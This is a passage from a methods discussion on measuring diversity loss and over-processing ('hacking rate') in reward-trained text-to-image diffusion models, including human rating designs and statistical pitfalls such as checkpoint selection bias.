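AWM and RAM are faster alternatives to Flow-GRPO. The MMD version of RAM adds a reward for staying close to the base model's set of images. Flow-GRPO lost about half of the base model's variety, and AWM lost more than two-thirds. RAM drifted about as far from the base model as Flow-GRPO did but kept more variety. Some drift is unavoidable, since a generator that learns to draw the right objects must change its pictures. Losing variety is harder to justify, although a precise prompt leaves less room for variety.

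Images can also lose variety for reasons other than training on a reward score. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found less variety with standard direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images, than with its own method. The gap widened during training. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) points out that generators built to finish in a few steps can give very similar images for different seeds. To isolate the effect of the reward, a team should run its base and trained models with the same number of steps.

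People can judge variety from grids of images, but they need to know what kind of variety to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using pairs of image sets for which they had decided the correct answer in advance.

| Instruction | Correct, sets of 4 | Correct, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
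| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Count the different kinds in each set, then compare | not stated | 77.9% |

Without a named attribute, one rater may think about the colour of the apples and another about the background. Counting helped with the larger sets, probably because eight images are hard to compare at a glance. In the main study, comparisons took 32 seconds on average, and raters agreed closely. The Vendi Score, an automatic diversity measure, matched the raters' judgments only about 65% of the time, even with well-chosen features. Its agreement with them rose to 80% when the two models differed more.

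A generator can also increase variety by ignoring the prompt. *T-DIG* (2026) guards against this by having raters score each set of four images for both variation and prompt match. One of its two win rates counts a set as the winner only if it is more varied and matches the prompt at least as well.

An over-processing study could add 40 prompts with eight seeds each. Raters would see the base model's eight images beside the trained model's and count, for example, the different settings or camera angles in each set. With five raters per prompt and 32 seconds per comparison, the 200 comparisons would take less than two hours of total rating time.

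### Lowering the rate without fixing the generator

No published study appears to have tested how easily a team could game a hacking rate, but several ways are easy to work out.

The simplest way to lower the hacking rate without fixing the model is to mute the colours after generation. If a model makes every tomato one flat red, a filter can make the red duller. Raters may then pick the picture less often, but the shading is still missing. Filtering is fair if users also get the filter, because raters should judge the pictures people will see. It is misleading if the team uses the filter only for the study or presents the result as evidence about the training method. To compare training methods, a team should show unfiltered images from every model or apply the same filter to all of them.

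Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured hacking rate tends to understate that checkpoint's true rate. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints in separate three-model studies of 100 trials each, and every checkpoint has a true rate of 33%. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the lowest of the ten will be about 26% on average. If the team publishes that figure, it reports luck as an improvement. The team can still choose a checkpoint this way, but it then needs to measure the rate again with new data.

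The new data should come from new raters and new prompts. New raters who see the old images could repeat the low result if the checkpoint happened to do well on the old prompts. Keeping the old raters is also risky, since they may have learned to recognise a model's look. Ideally, someone outside the team writes the new prompts and keeps them private until the team has chosen its checkpoint. The report should also give the checkpoint's reward score, because even a barely trained model will have a low hacking rate.

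A team could go further and train the generator to avoid artifacts. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS training, realism on a separate benchmark, WISE, rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470. A high ArtifactReward score would have been poor evidence of the gain in realism, because the generator had trained on it. The hacking rate would have the same problem if a team trained a reward model on raters' over-processing picks, because the generator would learn to avoid what those raters noticed and might keep any faults they missed.

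A team can also lower its own model's hacking rate by adding a badly hacked competitor to the comparison, which draws picks away from that model. A fixed comparison set prevents this. Every new model would be compared with the same base model, reference models and control images, at published settings. The organisers must be able to run the reference models themselves, because they need new images whenever the prompts change and a company may alter or withdraw an online model. When a reference model becomes too outdated, the organisers can replace it and test the old and new sets side by side once, so that readers can relate earlier results to later ones.

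### What a narrow question does well

A question about processing leaves out a lot, but its narrow focus also makes it sensitive. Albuquerque and colleagues' raters did far better when they knew which attribute to judge. That experiment was about variety, so the size of the gain may differ for processing. But the raters improved because people who look for the same thing give more consistent answers, and that probably applies to processing too.

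A general preference vote can hide a known fault among other changes. Suppose training makes skin slightly waxy in every portrait but lowers the model's share of the overall vote by only 2 percentage points, because people care more about the pose and the face. Measuring a vote near 50% to within 2 points takes about 2,400 independent answers. If the same waxiness raises the model's share of over-processing picks from 50% to 70%, 100 answers would be enough to show the problem clearly, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The developer would also learn what to fix, which a small loss in the overall vote doesn't reveal.

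A narrow question can only measure a fault that someone has thought to ask about. Few teams would have asked about unrequested people before seeing them on the beach. General votes and browsing the images are better for discovering new faults, which a team can then track better with a narrow question.

### Claims a low rate can support

A low hacking rate may not hold for different prompts, a different checkpoint or a different set of other models in the trials. Careful researchers therefore name all three when they make a claim based on the rate.

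| Claim | Does a low hacking rate support it? |
|---|---|
| Raters picked our model less often than model B on these prompts | Yes, if the gap is larger than its margin of error |
| Training added little visible processing | Yes, if the base model was in the trials and got a similar rate, and the raters could spot mild processing in control images |
| Our images rarely look over-processed | Only if raters also judged the images separately |
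| People prefer our model to the base model | No, this needs preference votes |
| The images still show what the prompt asks for | No, this needs a content check |
| Training didn't change who appears in the images | No, this needs many images from prompts that leave identity open |
| The model's images are as varied as before | No, this needs several images per prompt |
| The generator didn't exploit its reward | No, it may have done so in a way that doesn't look like processing |
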